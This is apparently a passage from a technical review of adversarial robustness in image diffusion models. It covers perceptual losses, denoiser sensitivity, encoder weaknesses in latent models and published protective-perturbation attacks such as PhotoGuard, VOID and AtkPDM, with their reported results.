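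The same calculation helps to explain purification. The theorem of Nie and colleagues does not establish how close the distributions of clean and perturbed images are at a given noise level. In their example, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and $t^*=0.3$, the SNR is about 0.66, and the divergence for a single 256 by 256 pixel image could be as high as 1,000. So the noise has not hidden the perturbation, and if purification removes it, that is because the denoiser does not restore it. Their bound on the distance between the purified and clean images does not guarantee removal either, because it includes the full length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise.

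A per-pixel limit also permits coarse perturbations. For example, brightening the whole image by 8/255 stays within the limit but changes the image's overall brightness, which is its coarsest property.

Another problem with perceptual losses is that what counts as perceptible depends on the network that supplies the features. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested similarity measures built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The measures had to pick which of two distorted images people had judged closer to an original. Under small attacks, the accuracy of the ordinary CLIP measures fell to 0.1% or less on average. Versions trained for robustness kept 19 to 29% under per-pixel attacks, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A perturbation that people cannot see may therefore greatly change the features used in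 a perceptual loss. A denoiser trained to match those features might learn to preserve the perturbation instead of ignoring it.

### What weighting can change

A denoiser that could represent any function of the noisy image and the noise level could minimise the error at each level separately. Multiplying that error by a positive weight does not change which prediction minimises it, so the best prediction would be the same whether the weight was 1 or 0.004. P2, min-SNR and equal weights would therefore all lead to the same denoiser, with the same robustness.

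Kingma and Gao provide the basis for this conclusion, though they do not discuss attacks. In their account, the common objectives all train the network to approximate the score, which is the direction of change that increases a noisy image's probability fastest.

Real networks have limited capacity, training time and training images. When two noise levels depend on the same parameters and the network can't fit both well, the loss weights determine which it fits better. P2 and min-SNR can affect robustness only because of these limits. Any effect should therefore shrink as networks grow and train for longer, and a result from a small model trained on 1,000 paintings might not carry over to a large one.

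Some evidence suggests that training can bring networks close to a common function. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) compared two networks trained on separate sets of images. Starting from the same noise, the two generated increasingly similar images as the training sets grew. Both used the same objective, so the experiment does not show that networks trained with different weightings also converge, but it makes large differences between them less likely when data are plentiful.

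A low weight does not always mean that the model learns less. For instance, the min-SNR weighting of Hang and colleagues lowered the training error on nearly clean images, even though it gave them a low weight.

A perceptual loss can change the best possible prediction. Suppose a pixel in the clean image is either 0 or 1 and, given the noisy image, is 1 with probability $p$. Under squared error, the best prediction is $p$. If the loss instead compares the squares of the values, a very simple "feature", the best prediction is $\sqrt{p}$. When a perturbation changes $p$ slightly, this second prediction moves $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ times as far as the first, which is 2.5 times as far at $p=0.04$ but only about 0.6 times as far at $p=0.64$. The example is artificial, but with real features, too, changing the loss can raise the ideal denoiser's sensitivity for some inputs and lower it for others.

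REPA's alignment term applies to hidden states, so a network with unlimited capacity could satisfy it and still produce the same output as before. As with loss weighting, any change in robustness would come from what a finite network learns.

### How sensitive an ideal denoiser is

The remaining premise is that a model reacts less to what it has learned less about. To test this, we need to know how strongly a well-trained denoiser should react. There is an exact answer for the ideal denoiser.

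Let $\hat{x}_0$ be the average of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability. A small change in $x_t$ alters those probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the rate at which the log-probability of one candidate $x_0$ changes:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_0\mid x_t) = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,(x_0-\hat{x}_0).$$

Candidates that lie in the direction of the change gain probability, and those on the other side lose it. Averaging this effect over all candidates gives the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the prediction:

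$$J_t = \frac{\partial\hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t).$$

*Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (Hen, Tirer and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula in this notation, and *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) derives the version for flow matching. The covariance describes how the plausible clean images differ from one another. The ideal denoiser is sensitive only where the noisy image leaves real doubt about the content. The training weights do not appear in the formula.

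A perturbation $v$ of the clean image reaches the denoiser as $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,v$, so to first order it moves the prediction by

$$\Delta\hat{x}_0 \approx \mathrm{SNR}(t)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\,v.$$

For example, if images vary along some direction like a Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the denoiser keeps a fraction $\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2)$ of any perturbation in that direction. At an SNR of 254, it keeps 99.6% when $s=1$ and 2.5% when $s=0.01$. A good denoiser therefore removes small changes of a kind not found in natural images and keeps the others.

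The same reasoning applies to the uniform brightening. If the average brightness of images varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the ideal denoiser would keep more than 99% of the brightening even at an SNR of 0.01, because it can average brightness over nearly 200,000 values. The response does eventually fade as noise increases. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which applies diffusion models to data from particle detectors, derives that the Jacobian shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ at the highest noise levels.

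Under light noise, the denoiser's Jacobian can become very large in certain places, as a mathematical appendix to *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids* (2024) explains. As the noise goes to zero, the ideal denoiser returns the nearest possible clean image, so at a point midway between two such images, a tiny change can switch the output from one to the other. The resulting error is still bounded. The perturbed image lies at a distance $\|v\|$ from the clean original, so the nearest clean image is at most $\|v\|$ from the perturbed image, and the output is at most $2\|v\|$ from the original. If one denoising step at very low noise produces a much larger error than this, the network has departed from the ideal denoiser.

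These statements are about the predicted clean image, and the relation is reversed for the predicted noise. A denoiser that removes $v$ from the clean image must include $v$ in its noise prediction, which therefore shifts by the whole perturbation, suitably scaled. This property is called equivariance. If the denoiser keeps $v$ in the clean image instead, its noise prediction doesn't change. A model whose noise prediction hardly reacts to a perturbation may therefore be leaving the perturbation in the clean image.

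### What training leaves uncontrolled

Training penalizes errors in the predictions, not in the Jacobian, so a function can be accurate almost everywhere and still change steeply. For example, adding a ripple of amplitude 0.01 to a perfect prediction raises the mean squared error by only 0.00005, but the ripple's slope can reach 10 if it is narrow enough.

Hen and colleagues looked for such departures in a pixel-space denoiser trained on ImageNet. The ideal Jacobian, like any covariance matrix, is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The trained network's Jacobian was clearly asymmetric and had negative eigenvalues, so pushing the input in some directions moves the prediction the opposite way. They found the same faults in a small model trained on synthetic data, where they could calculate the ideal Jacobian. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic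 representations* treats trained Jacobians as approximately symmetric and non-negative, so the two papers differ on how far real networks depart from the ideal. Hen and colleagues were trying to restore damaged images and did not run attacks, but an attacker could exploit the same departures.

Training with random noise also rarely exposes the network to adversarial inputs. At an SNR of 1, noise typically moves the image by about 1 unit along any one direction fixed in advance, while the perturbation in the KL example is about 28 units long. Unless natural images already vary that much along its direction, such an input will almost never occur in training, even at noise levels with full weight. The Jacobian is also a limited guide to the effect of a perturbation this large, because it describes only the response to very small changes.

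Reducing the weight on nearly clean images could therefore leave the model's response to them uncontrolled rather than small. The visible noise that Choi and colleagues saw with $\gamma$ above 2 suggests this. A denoiser that lets small random disturbances through is unlikely to remove adversarial ones.

Graikos and colleagues come closest to measuring how a perceptual objective affects sensitivity. They compared three existing models that use the same encoder and ImageNet data: the small SiT-S, the large SiT-XL, and SiT-XL trained with REPA. At each of 19 noise levels, they took 100 validation images and searched for the ten directions in which changing the noisy code altered the prediction most. They repeatedly fed the resulting change back in as the next perturbation, which gradually singles out the directions with the strongest response.

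SiT-S reacted least, SiT-XL more, and SiT-XL with REPA most, especially in the early and middle parts of sampling. Ranking the models by FID gives the same order. Their denoising errors were nearly identical, which confirms that ordinary error predicts sensitivity poorly. The small model's weaker response fits the idea that a network reacts less when it has learned less, but the perceptual objective came with a stronger response.

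These measurements are not yet evidence that REPA makes a model easier to attack. The directions with the strongest effect corresponded to meaningful changes in the image, and a denoiser that represents content better should respond more to those changes. The comparison also used existing models, so the two large ones may have differed in training length. The perturbations were applied to the latent code, so the measurements leave out the encoder.

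Graikos and colleagues then deliberately changed the sensitivity by training new SiT-S models on perturbed inputs. One version used random perturbations, which dampen the response in all directions. Another perturbed the input along the model's prediction error to amplify the response in the directions where it is strongest, since an ideal denoiser's error tends to point in those directions. Without guidance, FID was 59.81 for the unmodified model, 56.12 with damping, 54.43 with amplification, and 52.43 with both. Damping with ten times the weight produced worse images than no damping.

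With mild guidance, damping alone outperformed amplification alone (FID 27.73 versus 29.19), reversing their order without guidance. Graikos and colleagues attribute this to the amplified model's greater sensitivity, which guidance increases further and which may let errors build up during sampling. If they are right, a property that improves single predictions can make the full sampling process less stable. The combined model was again the best, at 27.10, so image quality seems to benefit when a model responds strongly to meaningful changes and weakly to meaningless ones. A good generator could in principle resist perturbations unlike anything in natural images, but it would still have to respond to changes in visible content.

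### Evidence from image classifiers

The best experimental support for a link between perception and robustness comes from classifiers. The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to the image shows which changes would make a given label more likely. This gradient looks like noise in an ordinary classifier, but in a robust one, repeatedly changing an image along the gradient for "horse" gradually produces something like a horse. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

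Robust training was known to produce perceptually aligned gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether training for aligned gradients produces robustness. They trained classifiers on clean images only and added a loss term that favors gradients that point in the same direction as target gradients, regardless of size. The best targets came from a diffusion model, as the difference between its score with a class label and its score without one. They computed this difference at medium noise levels. With too little noise, the two scores were nearly identical and their difference was not visually meaningful, and with too much, the difference no longer related to the particular image.

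The classifiers were tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | Total length of perturbation up to 0.5 | Per-pixel limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aimed at one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
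| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training, total length | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Aligning the gradients gave substantial robustness without any adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Stronger alignment gave more robustness. However, one variant still achieved 46.6% with targets that pointed from each training image towards a single arbitrary picture of the class, which is a crude stand-in for human perception. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the gradients any consistent structure. The quality of the targets mattered far more for a vision transformer, where the crude targets gave 15.5% and the diffusion model's gave 61.0%.

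Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that treats natural images as a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A gradient that lies along this surface points to changes that produce other natural images. They prove that, for very small random noise, the share of a model's response caused by changes off the surface equals the share of its gradient that points off it. A model whose gradients lie mostly along the surface therefore responds little to unnatural changes relative to natural ones. Because the result concerns only shares, such a model could still react strongly overall.

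Results on classifiers are only weak evidence about denoisers. Srinivas and colleagues show that an ideal classifier responds only to the parts of an image that determine its label, so it can ignore the background behind a bird. A denoiser has to reproduce the background too. Ganz and colleagues also constrained their classifiers' gradients directly, whereas P2 and min-SNR only change the weight of each noise level in the loss. Their target gradients came from an ordinary diffusion model trained without a perceptual objective. Such a model can evidently supply perceptually meaningful directions, but that isn't evidence of how its denoiser behaves under attack.

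The results are most relevant to diffusion classifiers, which also have to choose a label. For editing and generation, the closest counterpart is a loss that directly shapes the denoiser's response. Graikos and colleagues experimented with such a loss and measured its effect on image quality, but did not attack the resulting models.

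## Small perturbations and where the weakness lies

Most attacks on full diffusion models come from research on image protection, where the attacker wants to stop others from editing or imitating a picture. Nearly all of them search for the perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD) and differ mainly in the loss they maximise.

### Two targets for an attack

The standard attack maximises the expected denoising error over noise levels and noise draws, and takes a hundred or more PGD steps. In a latent diffusion model, the gradient of this loss has one factor for the encoder and one for the denoiser. With $r=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon$ for the denoising error, the chain rule gives

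$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,2\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}\,J_{\epsilon}^{\top}\,r\,\right].$$

$J_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the Jacobian of the encoder, which describes how the code changes with the pixels, and $J_\epsilon$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser, which describes how the predicted noise changes with the noisy code. A pixel-space model has no encoder, so the attacker can exploit only the denoiser's sensitivity to its input.

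Other attacks ignore the denoiser. PhotoGuard, an early protection method, picks a target image $y$ and maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{enc}}(x) = -\,\|\mathcal{E}(x)-\mathcal{E}(y)\|^2,$$

which pulls the code of the perturbed image towards the code of the target. This loss involves no added noise, so the attacker does not have to average over random draws. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, found the gradient through the denoiser weak and unstable and the gradient through the encoder strong. A third method, Mist, adds the two losses together and uses a repeating pattern as the target image.

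### The same attack on latent and pixel-space models

Xue and Chen ran the denoising-error attack on three latent and three pixel-space models. The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT-XL, which has a transformer denoiser. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion and two stages of DeepFloyd IF, which generates a 64 by 64 pixel image and then enlarges it to 256 by 256. They attacked ImageNet validation images for the two models trained on ImageNet, and 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits for the others, which were trained on captioned web images. They then edited the clean and perturbed images with SDEdit. The table gives the FID of the edited images at each limit on the per-pixel change, and their LPIPS distance from the originals.

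| Model | Type | FID, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| DiT-XL | latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
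| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Even the smallest perturbation more than doubled the FID of both Stable Diffusion models. The FID of the pixel-space models changed by at most 3 points, and the largest change was an improvement.

By other measures, the pixel-space models did react a little, though their edits still looked about as much like ordinary pictures as before. At 16/255, LPIPS rose for Guided Diffusion and for stage II of DeepFloyd IF. Structural similarity to the originals (1 for identical images) fell from 0.66 to 0.57 for Guided Diffusion and from 0.84 to 0.76 for DeepFloyd IF, compared with a drop from 0.73 to 0.37 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

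The six models differ in training data, size, architecture and resolution, so this is not a controlled comparison. Architecture and training data probably do not explain the gap, however. The attack worked on latent models with either a transformer or a U-Net, the older convolutional design. It also worked on latent models trained on either ImageNet or web images, and failed on pixel-space models trained on either. The closest match is between DiT-XL and Guided Diffusion, which were both trained on ImageNet and generate images at 256 by 256 pixels. FID rose by 89 points for DiT-XL and by 1 for Guided Diffusion.

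The DeepFloyd results are weaker evidence. A 64 by 64 pixel image has a sixteenth as many values as a 256 by 256 one, so a perturbation with the same per-pixel limit has only a quarter of the L2 norm, and less noise hides it. Stage II also receives the small image as a second input, which Xue and Chen left unperturbed, so it still had clean information about what the picture should look like.

Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks. One computes the gradient through the whole editing process, and the other steers the noise prediction towards a fixed target. Both failed against the pixel-space models, though the only evidence is example images. A later version of the paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, reports that attacks adapted to pixel-space models failed too. These failures do not prove that no small perturbation would work, because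 a model's randomness can prevent an attacker from finding its weaknesses. A later attack, AtkPDM, did succeed against pixel-space models.

### How the attack gets through a latent model

Xue and colleagues had already looked for the weak part of latent models. They tested PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM (an attack that uses the denoising error alone) and found that the largest change in any entry of the code was up to ten times the largest change in any pixel value, after normalising both.

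They then skipped the encoder and attacked the latent code directly, allowing changes nearly ten times the usual pixel limit. Even so, the denoiser's noise predictions remained reasonable. They concluded that the denoiser is much more robust than the encoder, and suggested that the random noise in its input may be the reason.

The two tests measured different things, so their results need not conflict. A large change to the code that came through the encoder ruined the edited picture, while similarly large changes made directly to the code hardly affected the denoiser's noise prediction. When Xue and colleagues decoded the perturbed images' codes without running the denoiser, the pictures already had the same blur, garish colours or target pattern as the finished edits. The denoiser had apparently worked reasonably well on a code that no longer represented the original picture. This fits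 how an ideal denoiser behaves, preserving any change that could plausibly belong to an image.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result from small-scale experiments in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. They ran PGD directly on the codes and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the altered codes, which decoded to pictures with an odd change of style. The fine-tuned model learned what the codes showed and generated similar pictures, without the chaotic output that attacks through the encoder cause.

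Yang and colleagues also traced a perturbation through a pixel-space denoiser. Its effect was small in the first half of the network, much larger midway through the second half, and small again at the output. They suggest that the network's shortcut connections, which carry features from early layers directly to later ones, dilute the perturbation. However, they then designed an attack aimed at the fine detail of the denoised image, and reported that it caused more distortion than earlier methods. A denoiser that resists attacks using the standard loss may therefore still be vulnerable to a small perturbation found with a different loss.

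More evidence comes from Xue and colleagues, who sped up the attack by dropping from the gradient the term $J_\epsilon$, which describes how the denoiser responds to its input. The attack then used half the memory and ran twice as fast, and it was no weaker. If it had relied on the denoiser's sensitivity, removing this term should have weakened it. They also searched for perturbations that lower the denoising error instead of raising it, and these ruined edits too, by making them blurry. A bad edit therefore doesn't require a high denoising error, and the attack seems to work mostly by shifting the image's latent code. *CAT* (2025) gives the same explanation for why these perturbations are effective.

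### The denoiser still affects how much damage a perturbation does

If only the encoder mattered, attacks that target it directly should do best, and some results fit this. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) perturbed images by up to 12/255, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate them and measured the FID of what it generated. On faces, FID was 80.6 without a perturbation, 110.8 with AdvDM, which targets the denoising error, and 176.7 with PhotoGuard, which targets the encoder. On artworks, the figures were 136.9, 139.0 and 192.3, so AdvDM had almost no effect there, while PhotoGuard worked.

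However, the strongest method in that comparison, Park and colleagues' own, uses a loss based on the denoiser and reached 212.4 on faces. It pushes the denoising error in the same direction for every image, rather than making the error as large as possible. They argue that a model trained on such images learns one consistent bias, which then shows up in everything it generates. Errors that point in a different direction for each image do not add up in this way.

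*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for editing when it compared 24 existing attacks at 8/255, with the editor adding a lot of noise. Smooth, which concentrates on the denoiser's predictions under heavy noise, was the most effective and raised FID to 160.9. Two encoder attacks, Glaze and PhotoGuard, reached 49.0 and 23.2, and random noise reached 5.6.

Both results suggest that the denoiser affects which changes to the code cause lasting damage. An attacker who takes this into account can exploit the encoder's weakness more effectively. Neither result shows that the denoiser is easy to attack on its own, because both losses reach the pixels through the encoder.

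The rankings of individual methods also vary between papers. PhotoGuard did much better than AdvDM in Park and colleagues' imitation tests, but worse in those of Qiu and colleagues, where PhotoGuard had an FID of 32.2, AdvDM 53.3 and Glaze 138.8. The two papers used different perturbation limits and training procedures, so a single comparison between two methods is not enough to show where the weakness lies.

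### Whether the encoder amplifies perturbations

Qiu and colleagues also challenge the claim that perturbations grow in the encoder. The encoder of a latent diffusion model produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each entry of the code, which is then drawn at random as $z=\mu+\sigma n$, where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise. Qiu and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch a change in its input, for both outputs. For five encoders from the Stable Diffusion family, it was between 0.63 and 0.88 for the mean and between 3.9 and 12.8 for the spread. By this measure, the mean, which carries the content of the image, shrinks perturbations.

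That seems incompatible with a tenfold increase, but part of the disagreement may come from how size is measured. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns the 192 values in a block of 8 by 8 colour pixels into 4 numbers, so the code has 48 times fewer entries than the image. If a perturbation keeps its total length but is spread over 48 times fewer entries, the typical change per entry grows by a factor of $\sqrt{48}$, or about 7. With the constant of 0.67 that Qiu and colleagues report for the first Stable Diffusion encoder, the typical change could still be up to 4.7 times as large as in the pixels, assuming that their constants are ratios of total lengths. The normalisation that Xue and colleagues applied would change this figure again.

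The estimates may also be too low. The true Lipschitz constant covers the worst perturbation, but for a network of this size researchers normally have to estimate it from examples, and those examples can miss the perturbation an attacker would find. The visible damage in the decoded images is better evidence that the mean can change a great deal.

Qiu and colleagues developed VOID, an attack that exploits the more sensitive output. It searches for a perturbation that inflates the spread, so that the code becomes mostly random, and it also weakens the guidance that steers generation towards the text prompt. VOID raised FID to an average of 365 across editing and imitation tests, compared with 113 for the best earlier method.

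VOID also kept disrupting edits when the editor added more noise. Edits of images protected by ACE, an earlier method, had an FID of 168 when noise was added up to step 100, but only 10 at step 900. With VOID, the FID was 286 at step 100 and 306 at step 900. This may be because the inflated spread makes the code so large that the editor's noise no longer covers it. The attack on guidance also contributes, so these figures do not measure the encoder's weakness alone. But whether the attacker shifts the mean or inflates the spread, the perturbation does its first damage in the encoder.

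### What this implies about perceptual training

The encoder is the part of a latent diffusion model most vulnerable to small perturbations, even though its training includes a perceptual loss. A perceptual loss alone therefore does not make a network robust.

The perceptual loss may not be the cause of the weakness. The standard image classifier tested by Ganz and colleagues was trained without one, and its accuracy also fell to zero at 8/255. Compression could also be responsible, because it lets many small pixel changes add up in a single entry of the code.

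Encoders trained in other ways are vulnerable too. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked autoencoders that build their codes from a fixed vocabulary of vectors. One of them, UniTok, is trained both to reconstruct images and to match them with captions, so its training directly rewards encoding recognisable content. Used as a classifier, it averaged 84.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attacks limited to only 2/255.

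Their results also show that a large change to the code does not always change the predicted label. Attacks on another of the autoencoders, TiTok, replaced about 125 of the code's 128 vectors even when they failed to change the label. TiTok's reconstructions of attacked images were heavily distorted, while those from a third design, FlexTok, kept the subjects clearly recognisable. Some attacks on UniTok changed the label while the reconstruction stayed close to the original. An encoder whose reconstructions look robust may therefore still produce codes that cause a classifier to mislabel images.

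Adversarial training did help. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned only the encoders, so that each would give a perturbed image nearly the same code it had given the clean image before fine-tuning. Training with perturbations of up to 12/255 raised UniTok's average accuracy at 4/255 from 0.0% to 51.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 84.1% to 72.8%. Training with a limit of 4/255 raised accuracy to 36.0% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. These tests covered classification, retrieval, captioning and questions about images, but not diffusion models.

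Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, applied adversarial training to Stable Diffusion's encoder. They trained it to reconstruct the clean image from a perturbed one, using both pixel error and LPIPS, and added a term that keeps the codes of clean images close to the original ones. With the retrained encoder, the FID between edits of clean and protected images fell from 221.1 to 68.4 for PhotoGuard, from 146.1 to 60.5 for Mist, and from 86.4 to 57.3 for Glaze.

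The original encoder was also trained with a perceptual loss, so that loss alone cannot explain the improvement. Training on perturbed images is the more likely cause. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the protective perturbations were apparently computed against the original encoder. Perturbations computed against the retrained encoder would be a stricter test.

This robustness trades off against reconstruction quality on clean images. When Lee and colleagues reduced the weight of the term that preserves the original codes, the encoder became more robust to perturbed images, but removing the term raised the FID of clean-image reconstructions from 7.9 to 15.5. The unmodified encoder's FID was 8.8, so the modified encoder with the term was slightly better on FID, though slightly worse on LPIPS.

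Among other encoders, Qiu and colleagues measured that of Stable Diffusion XL and a version of it with an added training term that makes codes rotate and rescale along with the image. This comes close to a controlled comparison of training objectives. The added term barely changed the Lipschitz constants, which are 0.86 and 0.87 for the mean and 3.95 and 3.91 for the spread. However, the term is not a perceptual one, and a Lipschitz estimate cannot replace testing the encoders with an attack.

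Other recent work changes the autoencoder's objective but uses "robust" to mean tolerant of perturbed codes, not of pixels altered by an attacker. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to an image's code and trains the encoder so that a network can predict the image's meaning from the noisy code. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) perturbs codes during training. Both aim to improve generated images. No published experiment appears to have trained the same autoencoder with and without a perceptual loss and attacked both versions. Such a test would not require training a diffusion model, because the encoder attack needs only the autoencoder.

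## Unrestricted perturbations and changes of visible content

The pixel-space models that Xue and Chen tested withstood changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value. An attacker who may repaint a wall or alter the texture of a roof has far more options. But without a numerical limit, the attacker could replace the picture with a different one, so researchers need another rule for which changes count as valid attacks.

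### What limits an unrestricted perturbation

The most direct way to decide which images an attacker may use is to have people judge them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) set up a contest in which a defender's model labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers may submit any image, however strange, that a panel of human judges finds unambiguous, and one confident mistake breaks the defence.

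Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, also require that the change not be noticeable. In their definition, the attacker turns an image $x$ into $x'$ by a transformation that has no limit on its size in pixel values. People must give both images the same label, and the model must get $x'$ wrong after getting $x$ right. Finally,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\right|\le\Delta,$$

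where $R_H$ is a person's rating of how modified an image looks. They use $\Delta=0.2$. The originals set the standard, so an altered snapshot may be as blurry or badly lit as the snapshots it came from.

Human ratings are slow to collect, and an attack algorithm cannot use them in its search. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) therefore replaces them with a bound on the LPIPS distance between $x$ and $x'$. This bound is easy to compute, but LPIPS can itself be attacked. *R-LPIPS* (2023) found perturbations of at most 0.05 per pixel value that produced large LPIPS distances between images with the same content. An LPIPS bound would rule out such changes even though people would barely notice them.

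A search can also be limited to natural-looking images from the start, for example by altering the internal inputs of an image generator. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) did this with the StyleGAN generator and showed 4,800 of the resulting images to crowd workers, whose majority label was correct for 99.2% of them. In a second test, the altered images passed as real 71 to 74% of the time, compared with 75% for unaltered StyleGAN images.

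Such a search does not guarantee that a change goes unnoticed, even if the image keeps its meaning. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images from six attacks on classifiers, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. None of the six met their standard of imperceptibility.

Many papers on "diffusion attacks" use a diffusion model to attack a classifier. According to a review in *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026), AdvDiff adds the classifier's gradient to the sampling steps, and AdvDiffuser applies PGD during sampling. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aimed for images that also fool classifiers the attacker has no access to. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a newer method, AdvDiffEdit, which needs only the classifier's final decisions. It edits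 an image along natural-looking variations until the label changes. The paper reports reliable success on 1,000 images within a fixed number of queries. These methods don't measure how robust a diffusion model is, but attacks on diffusion models have borrowed the idea of searching among natural-looking images.

### AtkPDM

*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used that idea against pixel-space diffusion models. Its attack, AtkPDM, protects a picture from SDEdit and succeeds if the edit of the perturbed picture differs from the edit of the clean one.

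Earlier attacks raised or lowered the denoising error. AtkPDM instead targets the features inside the denoiser, which in these models is a U-Net. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image into ever smaller feature maps and the second half enlarges them again. AtkPDM reads the features $U$ of the block in the middle. With $x_t$ and $x'_t$ for the noisy versions of the clean and perturbed images, each with its own noise draw, the attack solves

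$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}\left[W_2\big(U(x_t),\,U(x'_t)\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_l W_2\big(\phi_l(x),\,\phi_l(x')\big)\le\delta.$$

$W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to match another. Shih and colleagues treat the features as Gaussian, so $W_2^2$ has the same formula as FID. The constraint, which they call the fidelity loss, keeps the perturbed image close to the original in the features $\phi_l$ of VGG16, an image classifier.

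The full version, AtkPDM+, changes the image through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model under attack has no autoencoder, so AtkPDM+ uses this one only to keep the perturbed image looking natural.

1. Encode the clean image into a code $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into $x'$, then add noise to both $x$ and $x'$ at a random level between steps 0 and 500.
3. Move every entry of $z$ by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the distance between the middle-block features.
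4. If the decoded image breaks the fidelity limit, adjust $z$ until it complies.

Running steps 2 to 4 for 300 iterations takes about five minutes per image on one V100 graphics card. The simpler version, AtkPDM, uses the same two losses but changes the pixels directly.

Shih and colleagues attacked three models that generate churches, cats and faces, with 30 images for each. Half the images came from the model's training dataset and half from the web. They edited each clean image and its perturbed version from step 500 with the same random draws, so that any difference between the two edits came from the perturbation. They also attacked DeepFloyd IF. For comparison, they ran Diff-Protect, the attack by Xue and colleagues that lowers the denoising error.

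In the table, "input" compares the perturbed image with the clean one, and "edit" compares the edited versions of the two images. Higher LPIPS and lower structural similarity (SSIM) both mean a larger change.

| Model | Attack | LPIPS, input | LPIPS, edit | SSIM, input | SSIM, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | Diff-Protect | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Churches | AtkPDM | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
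| Churches | AtkPDM+ | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Cats | Diff-Protect | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Cats | AtkPDM | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Cats | AtkPDM+ | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Faces | Diff-Protect | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Faces | AtkPDM | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Faces | AtkPDM+ | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Diff-Protect | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
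| DeepFloyd IF | AtkPDM+ | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

On the first three models, Diff-Protect badly damaged the input image, but the denoiser removed most of the damage. AtkPDM+ changed the input far less than Diff-Protect did and changed the edited image at least as much. On DeepFloyd IF, Diff-Protect disrupted the edits more than AtkPDM+ did, but only by badly damaging the image it was meant to protect.

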